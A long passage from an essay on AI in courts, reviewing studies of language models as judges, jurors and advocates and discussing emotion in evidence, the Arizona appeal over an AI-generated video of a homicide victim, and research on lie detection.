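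Katz and Zamir also found that asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. GPT-4o, by contrast, responded strongly to precedent in the war crimes appeal. Perhaps the rules in the short cases were clear enough that a precedent added nothing. The models became somewhat less rigid when they were prompted about sympathy or asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making one. The formalism that Posner and Saran could not change in GPT-4o may therefore be a matter of degree.

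Questions about what is reasonable are another test, because they are where the law most openly requires judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 such questions. The models' answers generally followed people's but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also favoured the government and corporations more than people's did. This tendency would matter to Cole, whose opponent is the state, if it also appeared in criminal trials.

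### Consistent sentences

Consistency seems a clear advantage in sentencing, where different judges can give very different terms for the same conduct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was, which the paper treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

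That measure of accuracy is too easy to satisfy. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6 years, and the judges are on average 2.4 years away from it. A machine that prints "seven years" whatever the file contains is one year away, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and calls the average a conservative benchmark. But if the judges as a group are too harsh on one kind of offender, a model can score well by being equally harsh. Two cases are also too few to show whether a model changes its sentences in response to the right facts.

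A model can give very consistent answers that still differ from those of other models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised a client on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Advising a client is different from judging a case, but the experiment suggests that a court could get different results by switching AI suppliers, even if the law stayed the same.

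### How the file describes people

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gives reason to think that the way a file portrays people may influence models, although the war crimes result might suggest otherwise. Liu tested ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 for two tendencies that psychologists have found in people. The virtuous-victim effect is the tendency to think someone more moral because something bad happened to them. The halo effect is the tendency to let one impressive feature, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgements.

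Liu changed one detail of a short story at a time and aimed for ten usable answers from each model for each version.

| Change to the story | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad instead of returning it | Student's moral character rises 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The employer in a discrimination case is prestigious | Damages are 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
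| The embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness comes from Ohio State instead of Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rises 1.5 points out of 10 | Rises 0.1 to 0.6 points |

The student does nothing in either version of the iPad story, yet all five models rated her character higher when the classmate broke the iPad. The average rise was about 1.1 points, roughly double the rise in people. DeepSeek V3.1's rise matched that of people, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was almost four times as large. The halo effects were mostly smaller than in people, but Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human gap in damages, and DeepSeek V3.1 added about a year to the doctor's sentence.

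These results need some caution because the human figures come from other experiments and court cases with different wording, so a small difference between a model and people may mean nothing. The virtuous-victim effect was also less uniform in another story, about a sexual assault. When the woman had at first consented to intimacy, ChatGPT 5 Thinking raised its rating of her character by 0.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.1, compared with 0.2 in people, but ChatGPT 5 Instant and DeepSeek V3.1 did not raise theirs at all. When she had not consented to any intimacy, only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings, and neither raised its rating as much as people did. ChatGPT 5 Instant and DeepSeek V3.1 had already rated her 9 out of 9 in the version where nothing happened to her, so their ratings could not rise. Liu found no sign that these models rate a victim lower when she had at first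 consented, but for the same reason this does not show that they never do.

Liu's findings are compatible with Posner and Saran's, because rating somebody's character is different from deciding an appeal. GPT-4o could have rated the unsympathetic war crimes defendant's character low without that changing its ruling. But trial judges assess people as part of reaching a verdict. If Cole's judge asked a model how trustworthy Price seems, the bruises might raise the rating, and the rating would then support Price's account of how he got the bruises. That reasoning would be circular, because the trial has to decide whether Price is Cole's victim.

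The damages in Liu's discrimination case also varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking between $8 million and $35 million. The change of employer presumably explains some of that spread, but hardly all of it. The consistency that researchers found in prison sentences evidently doesn't extend to these awards.

Simulated jurors respond to emotion too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played individual jurors and read an emotional speech by the defendant. Their first impressions tended to stick, and the speech could help or hurt the defendant. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in place of the jurors, to see how the models reacted to things that had influenced people, such as the defendant's race and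 social status. If a model and a human jury reach different verdicts in an invented case, nobody can say which is right, because there is no fact about guilt beyond what the case's author wrote.

### The better advocate

Judges normally decide after hearing two sides argue, and one side often has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that this creates a tension. A judge who can't be persuaded by any argument hasn't really heard the parties. But if a judge always sides with the more skilful advocate, cases are in effect decided by which party spent more on lawyers.

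To measure where models fall between those extremes, they took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had some models write arguments of varying quality for each side and other models act as the judge. For example, the stronger advocate might argue for the landlord in one run of an appeal and for the tenant in another. If the stronger advocate wins both times, the advocate decided the case, because the facts and the law were the same. If the landlord wins both times, the model was responding to something else, such as the law, or perhaps a bias towards landlords.

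Suttle and Lillis chose split decisions because competent judges had reached both answers. Changing the answer is therefore not an error in itself, which makes the experiment a better test of judgement than the Kansas and Nebraska case. They also varied the order of the arguments and tried to separate the effect of an argument's legal content from that of its style. If a model favours the side that argues first, a court could partly correct for this by running the case in both orders. Correcting for style would be harder, since part of a good advocate's skill is finding words that make a sound point clear.

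Earlier research they cite found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, are harder to persuade. It also found that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. If that holds in court, a good advocate could fail to change a model's view of the wording of a statute but still change its view of whether Cole's push was reasonable. The earlier research is only a rough guide, because it mostly concerned moral, political and factual questions, with one speaker trying to persuade a model and no opponent.

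The models read five-paragraph summaries of the cases, and o1 wrote the English and Irish summaries from the judges' opinions. Those summaries may have left out weaknesses in the winning side's case that an advocate could have used. To compare how easily advocates sway models and judges, researchers would also need to give real judges the same arguments with the advocates swapped. Without that test, they could not rule out that even a very impressionable model is no worse than the average court.

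### Writing a judgment

Several of these experiments mainly score the result, but a judge also has to justify it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and five colleagues, 2025) tested the ability to justify decisions by giving three models the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a smaller model trained mainly on Polish text.

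Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The three models' scores on the questions were satisfactory, but the official examiners failed all of them on the judgment. The researchers report invented material, wrong citations of the law and weak argument. They had expected better, because the models had done well on past exams when another model marked them. On the real exam, the AI marks often differed from the committee's. If a court used one model to check another's draft judgment, the checker might therefore approve a draft that experienced lawyers would reject.

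All three models are now well behind the best available, so the failed exam is weak evidence of what a model could write in late 2026. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in October 2026, with about 89%, on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a leaderboard for a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Newer models plainly have more legal knowledge, but the Polish models also did well when the task was to pick the right answer. Someone would have to test the newer models on the written paper to find out whether they can pass it.

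In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on something closer to a full legal assessment. They gave it the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write an assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students rated its reasoning on 22 of the cases against the court's own.

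The researchers tried three sets of instructions with GPT-5.4. With only basic instructions, its reasoning scored 3.95 out of 5 for thoroughness, and its predictions were right in 82% of cases. When the researchers added an expert's description of the proper steps, thoroughness rose to 4.45 and accuracy fell to 77%. When the model worked out the steps from the court's official guide, thoroughness was 4.22 and accuracy was again 77%. Answering "violation" every time would also have been right in 77% of cases.

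In a sample of 22, the difference between 82% and 77% is a single case. The study therefore can't show that better reasoning makes predictions worse, and it could easily have missed a modest improvement. But it does show that a thorough assessment can come with predictions no better than guessing the same outcome every time. A judge who receives a well-organised draft should not treat its quality as evidence that the result is right. Matching the court's decision is also not quite the same as being right, since some of these cases were presumably close and another panel might have decided them differently.

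GPT-5.4 also relied on different facts from the court. The researchers scored the overlap between the paragraphs that each cited, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and got about 0.5 under all three sets of instructions. The score fell short of 1 partly because the court cited paragraphs that the model never received. Even so, this finding is more relevant to how models weigh evidence than the predictions are, because deciding which facts matter is a large part of weighing evidence. The raters found the steps of the legal test in nearly every assessment, but the researchers judged the analysis "substantively shallow".

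### What the written case leaves out

Most of these experiments test how a model or a judge applies the law to facts that somebody else has settled, or chooses a sentence or a sum of money afterwards. The facts GPT-5.4 received came from the court's published judgments, so somebody at the court had already read the full file, heard both sides and written down the facts that seemed to matter, in about 5,000 words on average. The war crimes judges got a richer set of documents, but they were deciding an appeal, so a trial court had already found the facts. Liu's stories state as fact that the classmate broke the iPad.

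Cole's trial is mostly about how to interpret the neighbour's silence, the decision the judge would find hardest. To turn the trial into a case for one of these experiments, an author would have to describe that silence in writing. "She hesitated, then said she thought it was Cole" makes her sound unsure, while "She considered the question carefully before naming Cole" makes her sound reliable. Either way, the author has interpreted the silence before the model or the judge begins. Giving both of them the same sentence makes the comparison fair, but it means neither has to interpret the silence.

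The judges in these studies also knew that their decisions would not send anyone to prison or cost anyone money. That might have made them less careful with the law or freer to act on their sympathies, so their scores may not reflect how they behave in court. The simulated jurors never discussed the case with one another, whereas a real juror who misreads the neighbour's silence may well change her mind when another juror remembers it differently.

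A better experiment would need witnesses and a known answer. Researchers could stage a scuffle on some steps, film it, and have lawyers question people who saw it from different windows. Judges could watch the questioning while models received a transcript or recording of it. The judges and models would then say who moved first, and the researchers could check their answers against the film.

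## Should emotion affect how evidence is weighed?

Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about how much the bruises on Price's face or his sister's grief should affect the judge. A film of the scuffle would not settle this, even if it showed who moved first. Some think feelings distort judgement and courts should screen them out as far as they can. Others think a feeling can be a way of noticing what matters, so a judge who feels nothing misses part of the evidence. If the second view is right, a court loses more when software condenses the sister's four pages into a sentence.

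### The case for screening emotion out

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wanted judges who could set aside "all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". Judicial candidates still make similar promises. At her Senate confirmation hearing in 2009, Sonia Sotomayor said of judges, "We don't apply feelings to facts."

The main argument for this ideal is accuracy, because feelings respond to things unrelated to whether a claim is true, such as how vivid a photograph is or how much a witness resembles the judge's mother. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Cole's judge can see Price's injuries but not what prison would do to Cole, so her sympathy is likely to go to Price before she has decided whether Cole did anything wrong.

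Experiments give this argument some support. David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty (2006) found that mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs became angrier at the defendant, and that their anger made the evidence against him seem stronger. Neutral photographs also raised the conviction rate, so gruesome content can't be the whole explanation. Emotion can affect judges too. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked judges whether a man who had put a false visa in his passport had committed forgery. Judges were more likely to say yes if he was working for a drug cartel than if he needed money for his daughter's liver transplant, although his motive had no bearing on the definition of forgery.

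Emotional influence is also hard to correct. The judges in the war crimes experiment responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but wrote only about precedent and policy. An appeal court can correct a bad inference in a judge's written reasons, but it usually can't correct the influence of a feeling the judge left out. Defendants who did the same thing also deserve similar treatment, which they won't get if the result depends on how well a victim's relative writes.

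Emotion can distort a verdict by changing what the fact-finder believes or by lowering the certainty she requires to convict. In the earlier calculation, the doctor's figures raised the judge's belief from 20% to 83%. If the photographs horrify her so much that she ends up 95% sure, she has treated the bruises as if the likelihood ratio were 76 instead of 20. Even if her belief stays at 83%, she might be angry enough to convict at that level because acquitting a violent man now seems worse to her than convicting an innocent one.

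Rule 403 applies only a mild version of the ideal of dispassion. The drafters' note describes unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", and adds that this basis is commonly, though not necessarily, emotional. But the rule favours admitting evidence, and someone fully committed to dispassion would probably want a stricter rule.

### The case for letting it in

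In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law* (1996), Dan Kahan and Martha Nussbaum argued that lawyers often treat an emotion as a force that moves people without containing any thought. They called this the mechanistic conception and preferred an evaluative one, in which emotions express judgements about what matters. Nussbaum, a philosopher, developed the idea in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). Someone who fears a dog thinks the dog is dangerous and being bitten would be bad. If the dog has no teeth, the fear is mistaken. Emotions can therefore be right or wrong, and people can give reasons for and against them.

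If Nussbaum is right, a judge who reads the sister's statement and feels nothing may understand every sentence without grasping how bad the harm was. Criminal law also requires judges to assess other people's emotions. If Cole says he pushed Price because he was afraid, the judge has to decide whether that fear was reasonable, which seems hard to do without some idea of what a frightening situation is like.

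Nussbaum wants judges to be selective about which emotions they trust. In *Poetic Justice* (1995) she borrows Adam Smith's figure of the judicious spectator, who cares about the people involved but has no personal stake. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) she rejects disgust as a basis for law because people often direct it at groups they already despise.

Susan Bandes, a law professor, argued in *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996) that emotion already pervades the law and that lawyers tend to notice only the feelings that seem out of place. For example, a judge's calm confidence in a police officer is partly a feeling, but few people would call that judge emotional. Bandes welcomed emotion in judging but still opposed victim impact statements in death penalty cases, because she thought they encouraged hatred and vengeance and could stop jurors from listening to the defendant's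 story.

Terry Maroney, another law professor, traces Hobbes's ideal in *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* (2011) and considers it unrealistic. She cites psychological research suggesting that hiding a feeling takes effort and can impair memory of what is happening at the time. A judge who tries to keep a straight face while Price describes the fall may therefore remember less of what he said. Maroney recommends that judges notice their feelings and examine the thoughts behind them. In *Angry Judges* (2012), she defends judicial anger when it rests on accurate beliefs and decent values.

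People who think that feeling is necessary for good decisions often cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient, Elliot, who lost some brain tissue to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little and made ruinous decisions. At work he could spend a whole afternoon deliberating about how to sort documents. His case may be relevant to judges, since much of their work is deciding what matters in a pile of documents. But Elliot had brain damage, so his case is weak evidence about a healthy judge who stays calm, and even weaker evidence about software that never relied on feelings.

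### Watching Italian judges deliberate

More direct evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* (Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix, 2024), which draws on interviews with Italian judges and prosecutors and observations of judges' deliberations in criminal cases. It argues that thinking and feeling form a single "emotive-cognitive" process in legal decisions, and that AI systems cut it off.

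Their criticism applies most clearly to software that predicts a court's decision from its past judgments. Developers of this software, they say, first reduce each case to its final judgment, which leaves out the hearings and the judges' discussions, and then reduce the arguments in the judgment to labels that a machine can process. An extreme example is a system tested in a Shanghai prosecutors' office. It was meant to select charges by looking for 1,000 "traits" in case descriptions written by people, and its developers claimed 97% accuracy. If a prosecutor doubted a witness but left the doubt out of the description, the system could not take it into account.

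The objection is weaker against a language model that receives the whole file, because the model at least has the sister's four pages as she wrote them. It still applies if the model learned how judges reason from published judgments, which is Posner's point about the "official story".

Observation and interviews are a good way to find out whether feelings play a part in deliberation, and Contini and colleagues make a persuasive case that they do. But these methods can't show that feelings made the decisions better. Testing that would require decisions with known right answers and a way to vary how much the judges felt. Someone who thinks judges should be dispassionate could accept every observation in the study and still argue that these judges should have felt less.

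Nussbaum probably has the better account of what an emotion is. Fear and pity do seem to contain thoughts, and those thoughts can be accurate, but the forgery experiment suggests that they are not always reliable. It seems sensible for a judge to treat a feeling as a reason to look at the evidence again. If the sister's statement upsets her, she can ask what in it is upsetting, whether it is true and whether the law allows her to consider it, which she might not have done if she had felt nothing.

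### Evidence with moral force

The US Supreme Court accepted part of the argument for letting emotion count in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight in which somebody fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault and with possessing a gun after a conviction for a serious crime. The earlier crime was an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief offered to concede that he had a conviction of the relevant kind, so that the jury would not hear what it was for. The prosecutor refused, and the trial judge let the jury hear what the crime was.

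The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this violated Rule 403. The name of the crime added almost nothing to the concession, because the charge required only that there was a conviction. But it could lead jurors to think that a man who had assaulted someone before had probably done so again, or that he deserved prison anyway. The four dissenters thought prosecutors could prove the conviction in the ordinary way.

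Justice David Souter, who wrote the majority opinion, limited its scope. He wrote that, in general, a defendant can't avoid the full force of the evidence by conceding a fact. Jurors have to be willing to convict as well as intellectually convinced, and prosecutors may use evidence to show that a guilty verdict would be morally reasonable. Souter wrote that "a syllogism is not a story", and he thought jurors who expected a story but got a bare statement might hold the gap against the prosecution. Pennington and Hastie's experiments suggest that his concern was justified.

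In Cole's case, a summary that replaces the photographs with "the complainant sustained bruising to the face and ribs" states the injuries without the force of the images. This is roughly the kind of substitution that Souter said a defendant generally can't insist on. It is less clear whether it matters when a judge sits alone, because Souter was writing about jurors, who need more persuading to do something unpleasant to a stranger than a judge who does it every week. But if some of that force is proper, a judge who sees only the summary has not received all of the prosecution's case.

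### Victim impact statements

The Supreme Court has found the emotional weight of grief harder to deal with, and it reversed its position within four years. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), a jury had sentenced John Booth to death for murdering an elderly couple, Irvin and Rose Bronstein, during a robbery. The jury had heard a statement describing how the murders affected the couple's family. The Court held, again by five votes to four, that such statements could not be used in death penalty hearings.

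Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that a killer often knows nothing about the victim's family, so their suffering reveals little about how blameworthy he is. Powell also argued that a death sentence should not depend on how well a family expresses its grief, or on whether the victim left a family at all. He added that the statements are very hard to answer, because a defence lawyer who disputes how much a daughter misses her parents will probably make things worse for the client.

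The Court overruled *Booth* in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Pervis Payne had killed a young mother and her two-year-old daughter and badly injured her three-year-old son, Nicholas. Nicholas's grandmother testified that he cried for his mother and didn't seem to understand why she didn't come home. Six justices held that the Constitution does not forbid such evidence. They pointed out that defendants could tell the jury almost anything favourable about their own lives, and that the law has always taken harm into account. For example, a robber who shoots a guard dead faces a heavier penalty than one whose gun misfires, although both meant to kill.

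The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025) quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who described victim impact statements as "a quick glimpse of the life" that the defendant chose to end. All fifty states now allow victims to make them. But under *Payne*, a statement violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, if it is so prejudicial that it makes the proceeding "fundamentally unfair".

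*Payne* is convincing about why harm should count, but less convincing about the influence of eloquent testimony. It is reasonable to punish a killing more severely because a child lost his mother, but much less reasonable to do so because the grandmother described the loss well. The Court had no method for separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the description, and no good answer to Powell's point about rebuttal.

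### Fitting, relevant and too strong

Lawyers who complain that evidence is "too emotional" may mean that the feeling it provokes is mistaken, irrelevant to the issue, or too strong. *The Moralistic Fallacy* (Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, 2000) distinguishes whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is right to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny, so amusement fits, even though it would be wrong to laugh. In court, a feeling can fit its object and still not help decide the case.

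| Feeling | Does it fit? | Does it bear on the legal issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Pity for Price on seeing the bruises | Yes, however he got them | Not on who moved first |
| Anger at Cole on seeing the bruises | Only if he attacked Price | Not on guilt; possibly on the sentence |
| Sorrow at the sister's statement | Yes, if it is true | On the sentence but not the verdict |
| Alarm at Old Chief's earlier assault | Probably | Not on whether he possessed a gun |

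Anger at Cole is the most dangerous of these feelings because it depends on Cole being guilty, and a judge can easily mistake it for a sign of that guilt. Pity for Price is less risky as long as the judge remembers that Price would also have bruises if he had started a fight and fallen down the steps.

The hardest part is deciding whether a fitting and relevant feeling is too strong, because nobody has a scale for it. A likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how far evidence should move a judge in reaching a verdict, but nothing similar exists for sentencing. American courts have had trouble with memorial videos for this reason, and two of their rulings show how unclear the limit is. In *Salazar v. State*, a Texas court held that a seventeen-minute montage of a murder victim's life, set to music from *Titanic*, failed the state's version of Rule 403. But in *People v. Kelly* (2007), the California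 Supreme Court allowed a video of about twenty minutes that the victim's mother narrated over music by Enya.

### The video of Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, during a road rage confrontation at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona. Pelkey had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's car, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. A court threw out the first guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

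At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, nine of Pelkey's relatives and friends described how his death had affected them. His sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video in which he appeared to speak. She had struggled to write her own statement, so she wrote one for him instead, and the family used AI to reproduce his face and voice from recordings and pictures.

The figure in the video first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". Following Wales's script, it then told Horcasitas that he and Pelkey could probably have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness". The video also included real footage of Pelkey, and the figure told the court that the video was "a true representation" of who he had been.

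Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He said he felt it was genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains that ten and a half years was the longest term available because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors.

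Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, because one of his shots hit another vehicle. His lawyer told Law360, for *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, that prosecutors wanted him to serve the two terms one after the other, while Lang let them run at the same time. Lang was therefore harsher than the prosecution on the manslaughter charge but more lenient on the total, since the nine years prosecutors requested for manslaughter plus the endangerment term would have come to more than eleven.

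### Why the appeal court vacated the sentence

On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new hearing. They knew of no earlier Arizona case on an AI-generated depiction of a victim. Because nobody had objected when Wales played the video, the judges could intervene only for fundamental error, a demanding test.

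The judges' first reason concerned reliability. Prosecutors argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, Pelkey, and believed he would have said these things. They added that it was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. The judges replied that the video showed no real event and came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They compared it with the photographs in *State v. Rose*, a case about the murder of a police officer. Those photographs showed a real event, the officer's children standing at his grave, but Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that they came close to being unfairly prejudicial.

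The attribution troubled the judges most. In their words, the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would say and what he actually thought. If Wales had stood up and said, "I think Chris would have forgiven you," the judge would have heard a sister's opinion. The video gave him the same opinion without "I think", in the dead man's voice. A summary does something similar, even without showing a face, when it shortens the neighbour's "Cole, I think" to "Cole moved first".

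The opening announcement did not solve the problem. According to Mealey's, in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the prosecution and the family had argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos at sentencing hearings. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, replied that the video never disclosed who had written the words. The judges held that no disclaimer could cure the error when the figure also claimed to represent Pelkey truly. They did accept the real footage. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, also reads the ruling to mean that disclosing the video was artificial did not stop it from presenting the sister's statements as the victim's.

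Their second reason was that relying on the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair, which is the test that *Payne* left in place. They conceded that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but thought there was "no question it played a role".

The phrase "undue emotional weight" was Reller's, although headlines have presented it as the court's main finding. She argued that a lifelike recreation carries an authority that the same words would lack if a relative read them aloud. The judges plainly thought the video had influenced Lang, but their reasons mostly concern whether his feeling fitted the facts. Admiration for Pelkey's forgiveness is fitting only if he would have forgiven, and nobody can know that. Whether the feeling fits the facts is a better basis for the ruling than emotional strength would have been, because the court does not have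 to decide how much grief is too much, and relatives can still speak as movingly as they like in their own names.

It also answers the best argument for the video. The Volokh Conspiracy article defended the video a week after the hearing as a small step beyond the photographs and video montages that courts already accept, and noted that the defendant's guilt was no longer in question. But the video went further than a photograph of Pelkey smiling, which shows that he once smiled, because it showed him holding an opinion about his own death.

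### How could forgiveness lead to a longer sentence?

The video seemed to be a plea for mercy, but Horcasitas received the longest available term for manslaughter. If Lang had simply followed that plea, the sentence would have been shorter. Reller therefore had to persuade the appeal court that the video had hurt her client, even though its message seemed lenient.

Pelkey's message of forgiveness could have increased the sentence by making him seem more admirable and his death a greater loss. Or Lang may have admired the forgiveness but ignored it because he had already settled on ten and a half years. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling Pelkey's relatives that they had demanded the maximum, but that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". The forgiveness may instead have helped Horcasitas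 by encouraging Lang to let the two terms run together. Lang's quoted remarks don't establish which of these happened.

This may be the weakest part of the ruling. Showing that the video played a role does not show that it made the sentence longer. The judges could answer that Lang could have given a shorter sentence, of nine years or seven, and chose not to after praising evidence he should not have relied on. That answer is reasonable but not conclusive. The defence may not have objected at the hearing because the victim's family was presenting a message of forgiveness, which a defence lawyer has little reason to interrupt.

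Lang's remarks are ambiguous too. He told the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", which suggests he knew he was hearing the family's opinion. Perhaps by "genuine" he meant only that their portrait was sincere. But he also credited Pelkey with "obvious forgiveness", although Pelkey never had the chance to forgive the man who shot him. Even the script's line about forgiveness expresses only a belief in it, without the words "I forgive you".

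In Horcasitas's sentencing, software produced the emotional force and a human judge gave it the wrong weight. The software supplied a face and voice that made Wales's words seem to be her brother's, and the judge responded to them much as people respond to a person, despite knowing they were artificial. People who worry about AI in court usually imagine the reverse, a machine misjudging what a person says. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told CBS News that judges and juries are used to believing what they see. Having a human in charge of the sentence throughout did not protect Horcasitas. A language model that received only a transcript would have missed the face and voice, but it might still have responded to the words, as the simulated jurors did to a defendant's emotional speech.

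Advance notice might have helped more, because with a day's warning the defence could have asked for Wales to read the script herself. The prosecutors knew the family would speak but not what they would present, and the family's lawyers said Arizona law does not require victims to disclose their statements beforehand.

### The family's reply and the further appeal

Wales doesn't accept that the video was too emotional. "Good. That was the point," she told KJZZ in *AI video of his victim played during trial*. She saw her task that day as making her brother a real person to someone who had never met him. She told Gault that no jury ever saw the video, that she made it only after the guilty verdict, and that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned it once. According to Bot Mutiny, however, the appeal court's extract from Lang's remarks contains several references to it. Wales also told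 CBS News that the defendant had "walls of protection" around his rights and asked where the victim's were.

Part of this is a strong reply to those who think evidence should be weighed without emotion. If *Payne* allows families to show a court who the victim was, they can hardly do so without causing sorrow, and two hours is not long to describe thirty-seven years of life. But it doesn't answer the objection about attribution, and Wales seems ready to work within the ruling. If there is a new hearing, she plans to read the same script herself, so the judge would know who was speaking.

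That hearing may not take place, because prosecutors are asking the Arizona Supreme Court to reverse the decision, as Casey (2026) reported on 30 October in *Court rules man should be resentenced after AI video of victim*. If they fail, Lang himself is expected to impose the new sentence, according to Gault. He would then have to set aside the video, which he has said he loved.

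## Can people or machines read sincerity and remorse?

Judge Lang felt that the video of Christopher Pelkey was genuine, although software had produced the face and voice. Judges also assess the sincerity of living people, and many lawyers think machines are least able to do this part of the job. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, Chief Justice John Roberts gave the example of allocution, the statement a defendant may make before sentencing. He wrote that judges measure its sincerity and that much can depend on "a quivering voice" or "a moment's hesitation".

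Roberts wrote that most people still trust humans more than machines to interpret these signs. He did not claim that judges interpret them accurately, and his point could be true even if humans do it badly. He also contrasted legal decisions, which often involve grey areas, with line calls in tennis, where a ball either hits the line or misses it. But whether a witness is lying is more like a line call than he suggests. Price either believes that Cole punched him repeatedly or he doesn't, which is hard to judge because no camera records what he believes.

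### The judgment of Solomon

In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor who also sat as a part-time criminal judge in England, uses the story of King Solomon to explain human judgement. In his retelling, two women claimed the same child and Solomon proposed cutting it in half. One woman agreed, but the other begged him to spare the child and give it to her rival, and Solomon decided that she was the mother. Buckland calls this an assessment of credibility based on a shared understanding of basic human emotions.

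Solomon could identify the real mother without studying either woman's face. He predicted how a mother and an impostor would each react to his threat to cut the child in two, then compared his prediction with what the women said. Readers of the story, who never see the women, can reach the same conclusion. In terms of likelihood ratios, he found a question that a liar and a truthful witness would probably answer differently. The test is weak against an impostor who has heard the story and knows to beg for the child's life.

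### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether others were lying. Participants were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

Experience did not seem to help, since police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than other people at judging the same statements. Seeing the speaker added little. People who watched video without sound scored about 50.5%, and people who read a transcript did about as well as people who both saw and heard the speaker. Appeal courts often defer to trial judges on credibility because the trial judge saw the witness, and this finding weakens that reason. It also suggests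 that a language model with only a transcript is at less of a disadvantage than Roberts's examples imply.

Demeanour can even mislead. Viewers of silent video judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% when they had one. Bond and DePaulo think speakers with such a reason look deceptive whether or not they are lying. Cole could go to prison, so he has a strong reason to want the judge to believe him, and his fear may count against him. Roberts's list of clues also includes "a fleeting break in eye contact", and Levine (2018) says people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact.

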